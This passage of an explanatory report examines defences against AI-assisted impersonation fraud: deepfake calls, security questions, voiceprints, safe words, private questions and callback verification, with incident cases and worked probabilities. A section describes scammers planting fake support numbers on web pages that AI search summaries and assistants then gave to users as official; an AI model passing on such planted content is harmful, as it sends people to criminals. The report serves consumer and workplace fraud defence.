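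A warning can also come during the call instead of in a briefing beforehand. Phone screens already label some calls as likely scams, but a blind person can't see the label. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2025) describes a study in which researchers called 36 legally blind and 36 sighted people in everyday settings. Before the scam message, they played no warning, a short spoken warning or one that explained the context of the call. They concluded that people heed such warnings, but with 72 people across three conditions, the study can't estimate the benefit precisely. The approach also requires the phone company or an app to recognize the scam before the person answers, which will be hardest when the call appears to come from a relative's number.

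### Faces on a video call

Studies of faces don't support people's tendency to treat seeing someone as stronger proof than hearing them. In their review of earlier work, Barrington and colleagues report that people do no better than chance at telling AI-generated portraits from real photographs. Some studies even found that viewers judged AI faces to be human more often than real ones. For video with sound, viewers did only slightly better than chance in some experiments but were right at least 80 percent of the time in one large study of political speeches. Müller and Choong cite an analysis of 56 studies, with 86,155 participants, that found an average accuracy of 55.5 percent across all kinds of faked media and 62 percent for audio.

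These studies mostly asked people to judge a picture or clip without the pressure of a live call. That pressure can affect judgment, as it did in the best-known video fraud. Early in 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the executive and other colleagues. The call removed the employee's doubts, and the employee paid out about $25 million.

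The employee was right to be suspicious, since a secret payment request doesn't fit how a company normally works. The video call was a poor way to check it. Each familiar face seemed to confirm the request independently, but the criminals had set up the meeting and controlled everyone else in it, so several fake colleagues were no better evidence than one. The call also made it harder to object, because doubting the request now meant doubting a group of apparent colleagues.

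People unsure about a face on a call are sometimes told to ask the person to turn sideways or wave a hand in front of their face. The advice assumes that the fake is a face swap, in which software lays a generated face over a live person's, and that the software will visibly fail on a profile or a partly covered face. Older face-swapping tools often did, because they had learned mainly from front views and lost track of features behind a hand. Someone playing a prepared video can't respond to the request, so an excuse about a broken camera or a bad connection should count as a failed test.

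None of the experiments above put people on a live call with a face swap, so they don't show how often the trick works today. They do show that people still listen for breathing, pauses and filler words, which voice software now reproduces. Difficulty rendering a face in profile is likewise a limit of particular software, and other fakes need not share it.

Asking a caller to wave is still useful if people read the result correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks a caller has a 50 percent chance of being fake. The picture visibly breaks up during the wave in half of fake calls and in 5 percent of genuine ones, because background-blurring software can also cut off a moving hand. If the picture breaks up, the chance of a fake rises to about 91 percent. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to about 34 percent, which is far too high for a large transfer. If better software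 lowers the share of fakes that break up to 10 percent, a picture that stays intact lowers the chance only to about 49 percent.

The trick also works only if someone uses it, and an employee would have to ask a chief financial officer, in front of other managers, to wave during a call designed to make suspicion seem foolish. A company could make this easier by having everyone, including executives, expect such requests, but staff who are free to question an executive on a call could just as easily refuse to approve payments there.

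## Do security questions, personal details and family safe words prove who someone is?

If a voice or face isn't enough to prove who is calling, the obvious next step is to ask something only the right person would know. Banks and help desks do this through knowledge-based authentication, which means checking people's identity by asking questions about them, such as their birth date or first school. Customers apply the same test to callers, usually without noticing, when they trust someone because he already knows their address or the last shop they paid.

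These checks assume that only the right person knows the answer. How much a correct answer proves depends on how many genuine people and how many impostors could give it. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of customers can answer a bank's security question and 1 percent of impostors can. A correct answer is then 90 times as likely from a customer as from an impostor. If leaked records let 60 percent of impostors answer, it is only 1.5 times as likely, so the bank's agent learns very little from it.

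The same arithmetic applies to a caller who claims to be from the bank. Some of the details that impress people were never private. The first digits of a payment card identify the issuing bank, so a fraudster who reads them out to a customer is using digits that thousands of other customers share.

### How impostors learn the answers

Data breaches expose many answers to security questions at once. In October 2026, people affected by a breach at Conduent Business Services asked a federal judge to approve an $80 million settlement, according to Law360's *Conduent Inks $80M Breach Deal With 62M Class Members*. They accuse the company of failing to protect personal and health information about some 62 million people. A stolen birth date or medical history remains usable because, unlike a password, its owner can't change it.

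Attackers can find other answers in public sources. In 2008 an intruder got into the Yahoo email account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for US vice president. Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues write in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* that its security questions were her date of birth and where she had met her husband.

Friends and relatives know the answers to many security questions without looking them up. In *It's no secret* (Schechter, Brush and Egelman, 2009), participants answered the security questions that the four most popular webmail services used at the time, and their acquaintances tried to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants wouldn't have trusted with their email password guessed 17 percent correctly. The participants forgot 20 percent of their own answers within six months.

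Companies also give away the answers to security questions. Fortune (2016) describes an impostor who contacted Amazon's customer support posing as a customer named Springer. The impostor had Springer's name, his email address and a false but plausible street address, all from a public domain registration record. That was enough for the support agent to reveal more of Springer's details, which an impostor could use to answer another company's questions.

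AI mainly reduces the work of collecting these facts. In 2008 it was worth someone's time to research a vice-presidential candidate, but not an ordinary bank customer. Software like that used in the Braunschweig experiment makes ordinary people worth researching too, although the experiment found nothing on the public web about nearly half of the university's employees. For those people, an impostor would need breached records or an indiscreet support agent.

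### Google's study of security questions

An attacker who knows nothing about the target can still guess. Researchers at Google measured how well guessing works, using hundreds of millions of security answers and millions of attempts to recover accounts. Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015), in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, found that the questions were generally far weaker than passwords that users choose themselves. The attacker in their calculations simply tries the most common answers first. Google (2015) published these examples in a summary:

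| Question | Users | Guesses | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite food | English speakers | 1 | 19.7% |
| Father's middle name | Spanish speakers | 10 | 21% |
| First teacher's name | Arabic speakers | 10 | 24% |
| City of birth | Korean speakers | 10 | 39% |

Forty percent of English-speaking users in the United States couldn't recall their own answers when they needed them. Some answers also change with time. Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea* reports that people gave the right favorite food 74 percent of the time after a month, 53 percent after three months and 47 percent after a year. The owner was therefore a little under four times as likely as a guesser to answer correctly after a month, but only about 2.4 times as likely after a year. This comparison is rough because the recall and guessing figures may cover different users.

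Some people gave false answers to security questions to make them harder to guess, but this weakened the questions overall because people tend to invent the same lies. A false answer helps only if it is random, such as a few unrelated words that a password manager generates and stores.

Asking two security questions instead of one stops more attackers but locks out more account owners. Google estimated that an attacker with ten guesses had a 1 percent chance of guessing both a user's city of birth and father's middle name. Only 59 percent of users remembered both answers.

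These figures are more than a decade old and predate generative AI. They describe an attacker who tries the same popular answers on many accounts, so they understate the danger from an attacker who has looked up the person's birthplace. Bonneau and colleagues noted at the time that Google used the questions only in specific cases.

### What the US standards body says

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for US federal agencies, had already stopped accepting security questions as a way to log in. It explained in *Authenticators and Verifiers* that they often rely on information that is "private but not secret." People give the same answers to many sites, so a breach at one exposes their accounts at others. Sites also often kept the answers in readable form, because the scrambling that protects stored passwords from thieves works only if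 the user types exactly the same thing each time, and someone may write "Central High" one year and "Central HS" the next.

NIST's current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid services from using knowledge-based authentication to verify who someone is. The volume on logins also forbids sites from prompting users to use facts such as a first pet's name when they choose a password.

However, NIST still lets identity services ask such questions as part of a fraud-management program. A wrong birth date gives the agent a reason to look closer, but a correct one proves little, so agents shouldn't give a caller access to an account just for answering correctly.

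NIST also tells services to keep failed applicants from learning which of their details were correct. Fraudsters use this information to fix errors in stolen records, a practice known as data washing. For example, an agent who says "that's not the address we have" reveals that the address is wrong, so the impostor can try another.

These rules bind few of the organizations that ordinary people call. They aren't meant to constrain standards outside their purpose (Temoshok, Choong et al., 2025), so a private bank or a retailer's help desk can still ask callers to name their first school.

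### Help desks that reset passwords for impostors

A company's IT help desk is a tempting target because its staff can replace an employee's password, however strong it is. The fraudster phones, pretending to be a locked-out employee. Agents are supposed to get callers back to work quickly, and at a large company they won't know most callers personally.

Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, says this is how hackers got into its network on August 11, 2023. In July 2025 it sued Cognizant, the company that ran its help desk, for $380 million. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes the procedure Clorox says it required. Agents were to send callers to MyID, a self-service password reset tool. If the tool was unavailable, they had to check the name of the caller's manager and the caller's MyID user name, then email both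 the employee and the manager to confirm the reset.

In a lawsuit that is still undecided, Clorox alleges that the agents skipped all of this. In one call it quotes, the hacker says he has no password and can't connect, and the agent offers to give him one. According to the complaint, the agents also reset the second login check and changed the phone number that received text codes. Cognizant denies responsibility, saying that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it "reasonably performed" (Carrier Management, 2025). In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case proceed (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*).

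If Clorox's account is right, the agents asked the caller nothing, so the case can't show whether the questions would have worked. They look weak, because a manager's name often appears on a professional networking site and a user name may follow a pattern that an outsider can guess. The confirmation emails were probably better protection, since a surprised manager could have raised the alarm whatever the caller knew.

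The attack on Co-op, a British retailer, is a clearer test because the agent did ask security questions. Rob Elsey, Co-op's chief digital information officer, told members of Parliament that the attackers impersonated a colleague and were able to "successfully answer a number of security questions" to have the account reset (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). They began to misuse the account about an hour later, on April 25, 2025. Co-op's systems detected this within minutes, and the company prevented the attackers from deploying ransomware, software that locks up files until the victim pays. But the attackers still copied members' names, addresses, contact details and dates of birth, which could be used to answer security questions about many more people.

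Intruders had entered the systems of another retailer, Marks & Spencer, eight days earlier. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attackers "appeared as an individual, with their details," and that the entry involved a third party. He estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. About 50,000 people work on the company's systems, and he said an attacker may need to be lucky with only one of them.

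None of these descriptions of the break-ins mentions AI. The hackers who contacted the BBC about the retail attacks spoke fluent English, and people who can talk their way past a help desk don't need a synthetic voice. The incidents are evidence, then, that knowledge checks fail against human callers. AI could worsen the problem by letting criminals without fluent English make such calls, or by letting one gang make far more of them. If, for illustration, a help desk wrongly reset an account on 5 percent of fraudulent calls, an impostor who called 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

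After the retail attacks, the NCSC urged organizations to review how their help desks authenticate staff before resetting passwords, especially for senior employees. In the BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks*, Lisa Forte of the security firm Red Goat describes one idea under discussion, a code word such as "BluePenguin" that employees give when they phone to change their login details. A single word shared by 50,000 people wouldn't stay secret for long. A separate word for each employee would be harder to steal, but the help desk would have to store the words, and an intruder who reached the list would have all of them.

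### Banks that accept a voice as a password

Some banks let customers log in by phone with their voice. The software turns recordings of the customer into a set of measurements, called a voiceprint, and accepts a caller whose voice matches it closely enough. Many banks once promoted this with the slogan "Your voice is your password," according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*. A voiceprint looks stronger than a security question because it depends on the speaker's body rather than a fact others can learn.

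Voice cloning lets others copy a person's voice. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account using a voice clone that a free service made from five minutes of his speech. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* reports that he could see his balances and recent transactions and transfers. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter fooled a bank in a similar test. Sherrod Brown, who then chaired the Senate's banking committee, wrote to six large US banks to ask how they were preventing such fraud, according to Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*.

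NIST requires biometric systems, which recognize people by physical or behavioral traits, to accept the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 tries. Testers measure that rate with impostors who make no effort to resemble the customer, so it doesn't apply to a clone, which is made to match the customer as closely as possible. NIST also points out that biometric traits are not secrets, because other people can often obtain them online or without consent. It bans voice comparison for logins and permits other biometrics only alongside a physical device that the user holds.

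The ban does not cover identity checks at sign-up. The volume of the 2025 guidelines on those checks still lists voiceprints among the traits that software may compare with a person's records.

In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication and that it terrified him that some institutions apparently still accepted it (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman Says AI Has 'Defeated' Bank Voice ID Protections*). American Banker found banks rethinking how far they could rely on biometrics, but some had not given up voice login by 2026. *Scam of the day*, a February 2026 post on the consumer blog Scamicide, says that many banks still offer it and call it safe. Susan Webb, an ombudsman at Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, linked to the Voice ID security page of the bank first direct in a decision, which the customer had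 until February 10, 2026 to accept. Neither the post nor the decision shows how many banks use voice login or what other checks they combine with it.

The evidence against voice login comes from demonstrations, which prove that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds. A bank might also check the phone that the call comes from, or require a stronger check before it moves money, and those other checks would then provide most of the protection. A customer who can turn voice login off loses only a little convenience by doing so.

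### A secret that appears nowhere

A safe word is a secret word that people who know each other agree on in advance so they can check who is calling. The main fault of security questions is that their answers, such as the name of a first school, exist in records, photographs and other people's memories. A safe word has no connection to the family's life, so a criminal or an AI tool cannot look it up.

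Families lose this advantage if they choose a word connected to their lives. WeLiveSecurity's *Safe word* (2026), an article from the security company ESET, advises against pets and favorite sports teams because criminals can find them on social media. People are also poor at inventing random words, as the predictable lies in Google's data suggest. A more reliable method is to roll a die five times and look up the sequence in a published list of 7,776 words, one for each possible result.

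A caller who gets three guesses at a word picked at random from a list of 7,776 has about a 0.04 percent chance of getting it right. A pet's name is much easier to guess. If half of all owners have posted the name publicly, and the three most popular names would fit 4 percent of the rest, a caller who checks social media and then tries those three names would succeed 52 percent of the time, more than 1,300 times as often.

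The gap matters more when software makes the calls. With three guesses per family, software calling 10,000 families would correctly guess about four random words, compared with 5,200 pet names. A family can further reduce the chance of a caller guessing its random word by allowing only one guess.

People forget a random word more easily than a pet's name. The next table adds two more invented figures, a 95 percent chance that a genuine relative remembers the pet's name and an 80 percent chance that they remember the random word. It also assumes that half of the worrying calls a family checks are fake.

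| Secret | Genuine relative gets it right | Impostor gets it right | Right answer: chance the caller is genuine | Wrong answer: chance the caller is an impostor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet's name | 95% | 52% | 65% | 91% |
| Random word | 80% | 0.04% | 99.95% | 83% |

The right random word makes the caller's identity almost certain, but the right pet's name should still leave serious doubt. A wrong answer is less conclusive in either case, and there is a one-in-six chance that a caller who gets the random word wrong is a real relative who has forgotten it. Families therefore need a second way to check, which for most means ending the call and phoning the relative's usual number.

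### Where safe words fail

Many families are likely to forget their safe word. People use passwords often enough to remember them, but a family may go years without needing its safe word. Half of the users in Google's study forgot their answer to the favorite food question within a year, and people may forget a word with no personal meaning even sooner. A daughter who has really been in a car crash may be too frightened to think of the word, and her parent may then refuse to help her in a real emergency.

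A single disclosure can also make a safe word useless, and WeLiveSecurity is too confident in claiming that a scammer "would have no way of finding out" what it is. A criminal with a clone of the mother's voice can phone the daughter, pretend to be worried about scams and ask for the word. If the daughter gives it, the criminal can then phone the mother in the daughter's voice and use it. Families can block this with a rule that whoever placed the call says the word first, so that a fraudster who calls either of them never hears it.

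The word can also leak through a family group chat that someone else can read, or a child who tells a friend. NIST handles a similar problem with recovery codes, which people use when they lose their normal way of logging in. The service generates the codes at random, and each works only once. A family can likewise choose a new word whenever anyone has said the old one on a call.

The most serious weakness of a family safe word is that the target may never ask for it. The word stops a scam only when the target asks and the impostor fails to supply it. If only 30 percent would ask, for example, a safe word could protect at most 30 percent of targets.

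| Share of targets who ask | Scams stopped with a pet's name | Scams stopped with a random word |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 30% |
| 60% | 29% | 60% |

Doubling the number of people who ask for the safe word helps about as much as replacing a pet's name with a random word. A family that practices asking for the word, perhaps on ordinary calls now and then, may gain more than one that agrees on a hard-to-guess word and never mentions it again.

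Deborah Del Mastro's call shows how hard it can be to ask a caller for proof. Arshad quotes her account of a man "barking orders," telling her not to speak and asking whether anyone was with her. The criminals cut off her daughter's supposed voice after a few frightened words, so she had almost no time to question it. According to WeLiveSecurity, criminals usually play the clone for a few seconds at a time and mix it with sobbing.

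Even so, a parent in that position can tell the caller to ask the daughter for the safe word. A real kidnapper wants the family to believe him, so he has good reason to ask her. A caller who refuses gives the parent reason to doubt him, although few parents would feel able to act on that doubt while a stranger threatens their child.

Safe words also do nothing against strangers, because nobody has one with a tax office, a police force or an investment adviser they met online. They address distress-call scams, which are frightening but, going by the FBI's figures, account for only a small part of the recorded losses.

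Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati who studies voices and persuasion, told Arshad that a voice resembling one we know lowers our defenses, so she recommends a code word. The FBI gives the same advice. The WeLiveSecurity article accompanies this advice with survey figures from Hiya, a company that sells protection against unwanted calls, showing that one in four Americans believe they received a deepfake voice call in the past year. The figures don't measure how many families have agreed on a code word or how many would remember to use it.

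None of the cloned-voice experiments described earlier gave people a safe word and then phoned them. A good test would randomly assign families to agree on a word or not, wait several months and then call them with a cloned voice. Researchers would record how many people asked for the word and, on genuine calls, how many relatives had forgotten it. Without such results, the case for safe words relies on good reasoning about secrecy but only guesses about whether people would remember and use them.

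### A question about a recent conversation

People who have no safe word, or can't remember it, can ask the other person about something only the two of them know. The best-known success was at the carmaker Ferrari. In July 2024, according to Bloomberg, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that appeared to be from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. They came from an unfamiliar number, mentioned a big acquisition and asked for the executive's help and discretion.

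A phone call followed, in a voice that reproduced Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said he was using a different number because the matter was so confidential, and that he needed a currency-hedging transaction. The executive noticed a slight mechanical quality in the voice. He said he had to verify the caller's identity and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

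This was a knowledge-based check, the method that failed at Co-op, but it relied on a much better fact. The fact was only days old, so no earlier breach could have contained it. Few people were likely to know it, and the question had too many possible answers for a lucky guess. The caller also couldn't prepare, because the executive chose the question on the spot. The two men didn't have to agree on anything beforehand, which makes the method useful between colleagues who would find a safe word awkward.

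The method has limits too. A criminal who has been reading someone's email may know about a book that the chief executive recommended in a message, so the question should be about something said aloud. An impostor has an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the question contains a fact, such as "Did Anna get the job in Leeds?", the impostor can use that fact to deceive the next relative. Genuine people also forget conversations, and a busy chief executive might not remember which book he recommended to whom.

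One reported success doesn't show how often such questions work. The Ferrari story became public because the executive asked a question and the caller gave up. An impostor could instead have said he was about to board a plane and had no time for games, and some employees would have stopped asking.

The executive also acted on a suspicion he already had, as the finance employee at Arup did at first. Asking any of the familiar faces on the Arup video call a private question would have been a better test than the call itself, because the criminals could fake a colleague's appearance without knowing what that colleague and the employee had discussed over lunch.

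## Does hanging up and calling back still work?

With callback verification, people don't have to judge a voice or test a caller's memory. The FTC recommended it as a defense against cloned voices in March 2023, according to WGCU (2023), a public radio station in Florida. In his December 2026 article, Huffman similarly tells readers to use a phone number or app they already trust.

The method has four steps, and each does a separate job:

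1. End the contact. The caller can no longer hurry, threaten or interrupt.
2. Find a number independently. For a relative, it is usually already saved in the phone. For a company, the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American nonprofit, suggests the official website or an account statement. It warns against redialing the number that called, because criminals can fake it.
3. Place the call. The phone network connects it to whoever holds that number.
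4. Confirm the request itself, such as whether a supplier really has a new bank account. It is safer to ask the supplier to read out its account number than to read out the one in the email, because a busy clerk may say yes without checking.

### What a perfect voice clone can't do

When a scammer calls, they choose who you talk to. The FTC warns that scammers can make any name or number appear on the screen, so caller ID can't confirm who is calling.

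Faking caller ID changes what the target's phone displays, but it doesn't redirect calls to the real number. If a mother hangs up on a fake daughter and taps her daughter's name in her contacts, the real daughter's phone rings, however good the criminal's voice clone is. To defeat the callback, the criminal also needs to control the daughter's number or one of the two phones.

As a made-up example, suppose a voice clone fools 60 percent of listeners and one criminal in 1,000 has also taken over the relative's number. The scam then fools 60 percent of people who trust the voice and 0.06 percent of people who call back. A perfect clone would fool everyone who trusts the voice, but only 0.1 percent of those who call back.

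The FBI's annual report says that criminals can use voice cloning to request wire payments, which describes calls that criminals make. It doesn't say that callbacks fail. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade press article about the report, nevertheless tells companies that voice cloning means they can no longer rely on a callback to a "known" number or on a voice that sounds right. Its own example, a call in an executive's cloned voice to back up emailed payment instructions, is also an incoming call.

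SecureWorld is right about the voice. It would also be right about the number if it means one the criminal supplied, as its quotation marks may imply. But using such a number was a mistake long before voice cloning. The same article recommends confirming large wire requests through a separate channel, and a callback is one way to do that. In its advice to business customers, U.S. Bank treats the FBI report as a reason to strengthen verification.

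Vonage, which sells business phone services, says that procedures such as a mandatory callback to a known number "don't degrade as AI improves." That is fair for numbers people already have, but too optimistic for numbers they have to look up, because many people now look them up with AI tools.

### Numbers that lead to the criminal

The simplest mistake is to call a number given in the message. A text about a suspicious payment may list a number for a "fraud department," and customers who call it may trust the person who answers more because they placed the call themselves. Replying to an email has the same fault if criminals control the account that sent it, as does joining a meeting that the sender arranged, which is how the Arup employee tried to settle their doubts.

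Many people will not have the right number saved, because phone fraudsters pose as institutions far more often than as friends or relatives. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026), a dataset of Chinese phone-fraud calls, labels 5,779 of the fraudsters' conversational turns as impersonating institutions and 205 as impersonating acquaintances. A language model assigned the labels, and people checked a sample. Long calls weigh more because the figures count turns. Fraud in China may also differ from fraud elsewhere. Even so, a ratio of 28 to 1 suggests that most callbacks would have to go to a bank, police force or government office.

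Alex Rivlin, a real estate executive, needed transport to his cruise ship. He couldn't find a customer service number in Royal Caribbean's app, so he searched Google and called one highlighted in an AI-written summary. The person who answered knew the price and pickup points of the shuttles in Venice, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. The next day he found two bogus charges on his card. He canceled the card, and the charges were reversed. The Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) reports that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. Google said it had acted on several of the examples, and OpenAI said its answers can take time to update after a website removes a fake number.

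Criminals post these numbers on review sites, message boards and other pages as if they belonged to the company. Graphika, which investigates online manipulation, describes in *Dial F for Fraud* fake PDF support guides on 14 websites that criminals had probably hacked. They included local government and university sites, which search engines tend to rank highly. The guides gave fake numbers for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App. Graphika has tracked one of those numbers in similar scams since at least November 2016, so the trick is older than AI search summaries. AARP's podcast on scams warned about fake numbers in Google results in 2023.

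In Graphika's example, an AI summary listed the scam number as a main contact alongside genuine guidance. A reader who sees a single answer has less reason to notice that it came from an odd PDF on a university site. The campaign also targeted people trying to report fraud, so it could catch someone who had correctly hung up on one scammer and then searched for the company's real number.

Researchers have found similar campaigns aimed at airline customers. CYJAX, a security firm, found more than 154 fake support pages for 14 airlines. Aurascape, which sells security products for AI systems, reported in December 2025 that an AI assistant gave a scam number as the official Emirates reservations line and gave the same number for British Airways. These examples show that AI tools sometimes give out scam numbers, but not how often.

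*AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a study by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, put 178 questions, such as what Chase Bank's phone number is, to seven AI tools. The tools gave a number 91 percent of the time, but only 64 percent matched the company's customer service page. The other 36 percent were not necessarily scams. Seer found several different numbers for the hotel group IHG, for example, and all of them may reach it. The figures are also hard to reconcile, since Seer ranks ChatGPT as the least accurate tool but gives it 68 percent, which is higher than the overall match rate of 64 percent.

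Seer found that when an AI search tool cited a page, the phone number it gave was on that page 93 percent of the time. The tools were mostly copying numbers, and 59 percent of the sources they cited were third-party sites, some of which let anyone post. iDrop News' *FBI Says ‘Take a Beat’ — And Don’t Trust AI Search for Numbers* suggests comparing any number with the one on the back of a payment card, which a criminal cannot change.

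### When a criminal answers the right number

Phone malware can defeat a callback even when the person dials the correct number. FakeCall, a malicious Android app that researchers first identified in 2022, becomes the phone's default calling app. When the victim calls the bank, it can connect the call to a criminal instead, behind a screen that imitates the normal dialer, according to an alert from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial center. Infection usually starts with a phishing message that persuades the target to install an app file. *New version of Android malware FakeCall redirects bank calls to scammers* (Paganini, 2024) reports that the targets are mainly in South Korea. The security firm Zimperium has found 13 new variants, according to TechSpot.

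FakeCall doesn't need AI, because the criminal who answers poses as a bank employee whose voice the customer has never heard. But the criminal must first infect the phone, which takes more work than placing a call.

In a SIM swap, a criminal gets a phone company to move someone's number to the criminal's own SIM card, and then receives that person's calls. With a clone of the owner's voice, the criminal could answer a relative's callback convincingly. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, fewer than one in 1,000 of all complaints, with losses of $17.4 million. SIM swap complaints had fallen from 1,075 in 2023, while voice-cloning tools became much easier to get. Only 14 of the 2025 SIM swap complaints mentioned AI, with losses of about $13,000. Even these totals probably overstate how often criminals swap SIMs to intercept callbacks, since they often do it to receive login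 codes.

Messaging and social media accounts are easier to take over than phone numbers, and a cloned voice matters much more when the callback goes through one. Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) describes a criminal who breaks into someone's social media account, copies their voice from the videos there and phones a relative. If the relative tries to check by calling back through the same account, the criminal answers in the cloned voice. Live voice-conversion software, described in a CNN story on KEYT, a California television station, would let the criminal hold a normal conversation. Trend Micro sells security software and doesn't identify a victim of this method, but the reasoning is sound because the criminal controls the account used for the callback.

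Companies face a slower version. A criminal who poses as a supplier may first ask an accounts clerk to update the supplier's phone number, then send new bank details weeks later. The clerk follows the rules, calls the number on file and reaches the criminal. In a related case, Clorox alleges in a lawsuit that a hacker got help-desk agents to change the phone number that received an employee's text codes. Any later check that relied on that number would have reached the hacker. AI tools can make the request to change a number sound more natural, but the fraud succeeds because the company checks payments more carefully than changes to its contact records.

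### When the call never happens

Most of these attacks require preparation, so it is simpler to stop the target from calling anyone. According to the FTC's November 2026 alert, summarized in CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026), callers posing as grandchildren often demand secrecy and immediate payment. In Roy's *Signs a relative may be caught in a scam*, Eva Velasquez, head of the Identity Theft Resource Center, names secrecy and urgency as scammers' two main tactics. Secrecy keeps the target from calling relatives who could quickly expose the lie, and urgency makes even a short delay seem dangerous. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told CNN there was "no time to think" when a criminal targeted him with a clone of his son's voice.

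Hanging up is the hardest part of a callback when the caller keeps the target on the line. Deborah Del Mastro believed that hanging up would endanger her daughter, who was at work when Del Mastro finally phoned her. But in a kidnapping call, the parent mainly needs to reach the child, and can do that without hanging up. A spouse can call from another phone, or the parent can text a friend to do it. Scammers who ask whether the target is alone may be trying to prevent this.

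Some older landline networks also kept a call open for a while after the recipient hung up. A criminal could stay on the line, play a dial tone and answer no matter what number the recipient dialed. Calling back from a different phone avoids this.

The person called may also fail to answer. Worried relatives can easily take silence as support for the story, but it is no evidence either way. If three people might know where the daughter is, and each has an independent 60 percent chance of answering, a parent who calls all three will reach at least one about 94 percent of the time. An incoming call a minute after an unanswered callback may be from the criminal, even if it shows the daughter's name.

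The failures differ in how much they depend on AI and in what prevents them.

| How the callback fails | What AI adds | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The number came from the message | A more convincing message | The number on a card, statement or contact list |
| Search results or AI answers give a fake number | AI tools repeat planted numbers as answers | The company's own website or app |
| Malware diverts the call | Nothing essential | A different phone |
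| A criminal has taken over the number | A clone to answer with | A second person who knows the caller, or a private question |
| A criminal has taken over a messaging account | A clone to answer with | An ordinary phone call |
| Someone altered the supplier's record | A more fluent request for the change | Confirming the change with the old contact |
| Nobody answers | Nothing | Other relatives or colleagues |
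| The caller demands secrecy or stays on the line | A more believable emergency | Another person with another phone |

### Checking payments at work

Companies can make the callback a rule, so that it depends less on one employee's nerve. The rule usually covers new payees, changes to bank details and unusual transfers. The employee who receives the request calls a contact on a list the company already has, and a second employee has to approve the payment.

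A second approver helps only if they check independently. Suppose that one employee in five would skip the callback under pressure from a supposed chief executive. If two employees must each make their own check, and their lapses are unrelated, both will skip it one time in 25. If the second approves whatever the first has signed, the request will go through without a callback one time in five.

The contact list needs as much protection as the money. An employee who gets a request to change a supplier's number should confirm it by calling the old number, and a different employee should make the change. Otherwise, anyone who can edit the list can redirect the callbacks.

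The rule also has to apply to executives. If the chief executive can waive the check, so can anyone who successfully imitates the chief executive. Criminals will claim any exception the company allows, including one for urgent payments. Executives can make the check easier by telling staff in advance that they expect a callback, so that an accounts clerk who rings back isn't defying an instruction.

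The rule does delay honest payments. At a hypothetical company that makes 20 such payments a month and spends ten minutes checking each one, the checks would take 40 hours a year, or $2,000 of staff time at $50 an hour. Victims who reported business email compromise to the FBI in 2025 lost about $123,000 on average, so the checks would pay for themselves if they prevented one such loss every 60 years. A small firm might lose less, but it would also make fewer payments.

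The FBI's report describes cases that show how much harder it is to check afterward. In March 2025 an older person in Missouri who was buying a property received an email, apparently from their title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. The money went to the account of another fraud victim, whom scammers had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI's recovery team got the banks to freeze the account. The next month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank alerted the city's bank, which recalled the wire after the instructions turned out to be fraudulent.

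In August, home buyers wired over $449,000 after people posing as their attorneys emailed them. The buyers reported the fraud to their bank, but their real attorneys could not reach the receiving bank. The FBI's team then found the full amount still in the account, on hold.

The FBI doesn't mention AI in any of these cases or say whether anyone phoned to check before paying. A call to the title company or law firm, using a number from the original paperwork, would probably have exposed the fake instructions. The Oregon case is the clearest example of a check on payment instructions defeating a fraud, but the check came after the money had been sent, and only because another victim had already reported the account.

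Most victims who rely on recovery are less lucky than these three. In 2025 the FBI's team handled 3,900 cases in which criminals tried to steal about $1.16 billion, and froze $679 million (58 percent). The criminals got the remaining $485 million, even though these victims had reported the fraud in enough detail for the team to act.

### How often do people call back?

Researchers don't seem to have measured how often people call back during a scam. The closest study of real calls is *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, in which participants looked back on the researchers' fake scam calls and other unsolicited calls. They described declining calls from unfamiliar numbers, or letting them go to voicemail and then listening to the recording. These habits keep many strangers away, and voicemail gives people time to think, but both habits are less useful when the screen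 shows a relative's name.

Other experiments offer only indirect evidence. About half of the working adults in the study by Francia and colleagues said they would investigate a simulated phishing email, but that can mean much less than phoning the sender. In the test with the automated caller, 48 of the 240 people playing secretaries put the caller off. Those who suggested an email or a transfer moved the request to a channel the caller didn't control, which is the main purpose of a callback.

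Published incident reports can't show what share of callbacks succeed, because a successful callback leaves no loss to report. The case for calling back rests on how phone calls work and on failures that have identifiable causes, such as a planted number or an infected phone.

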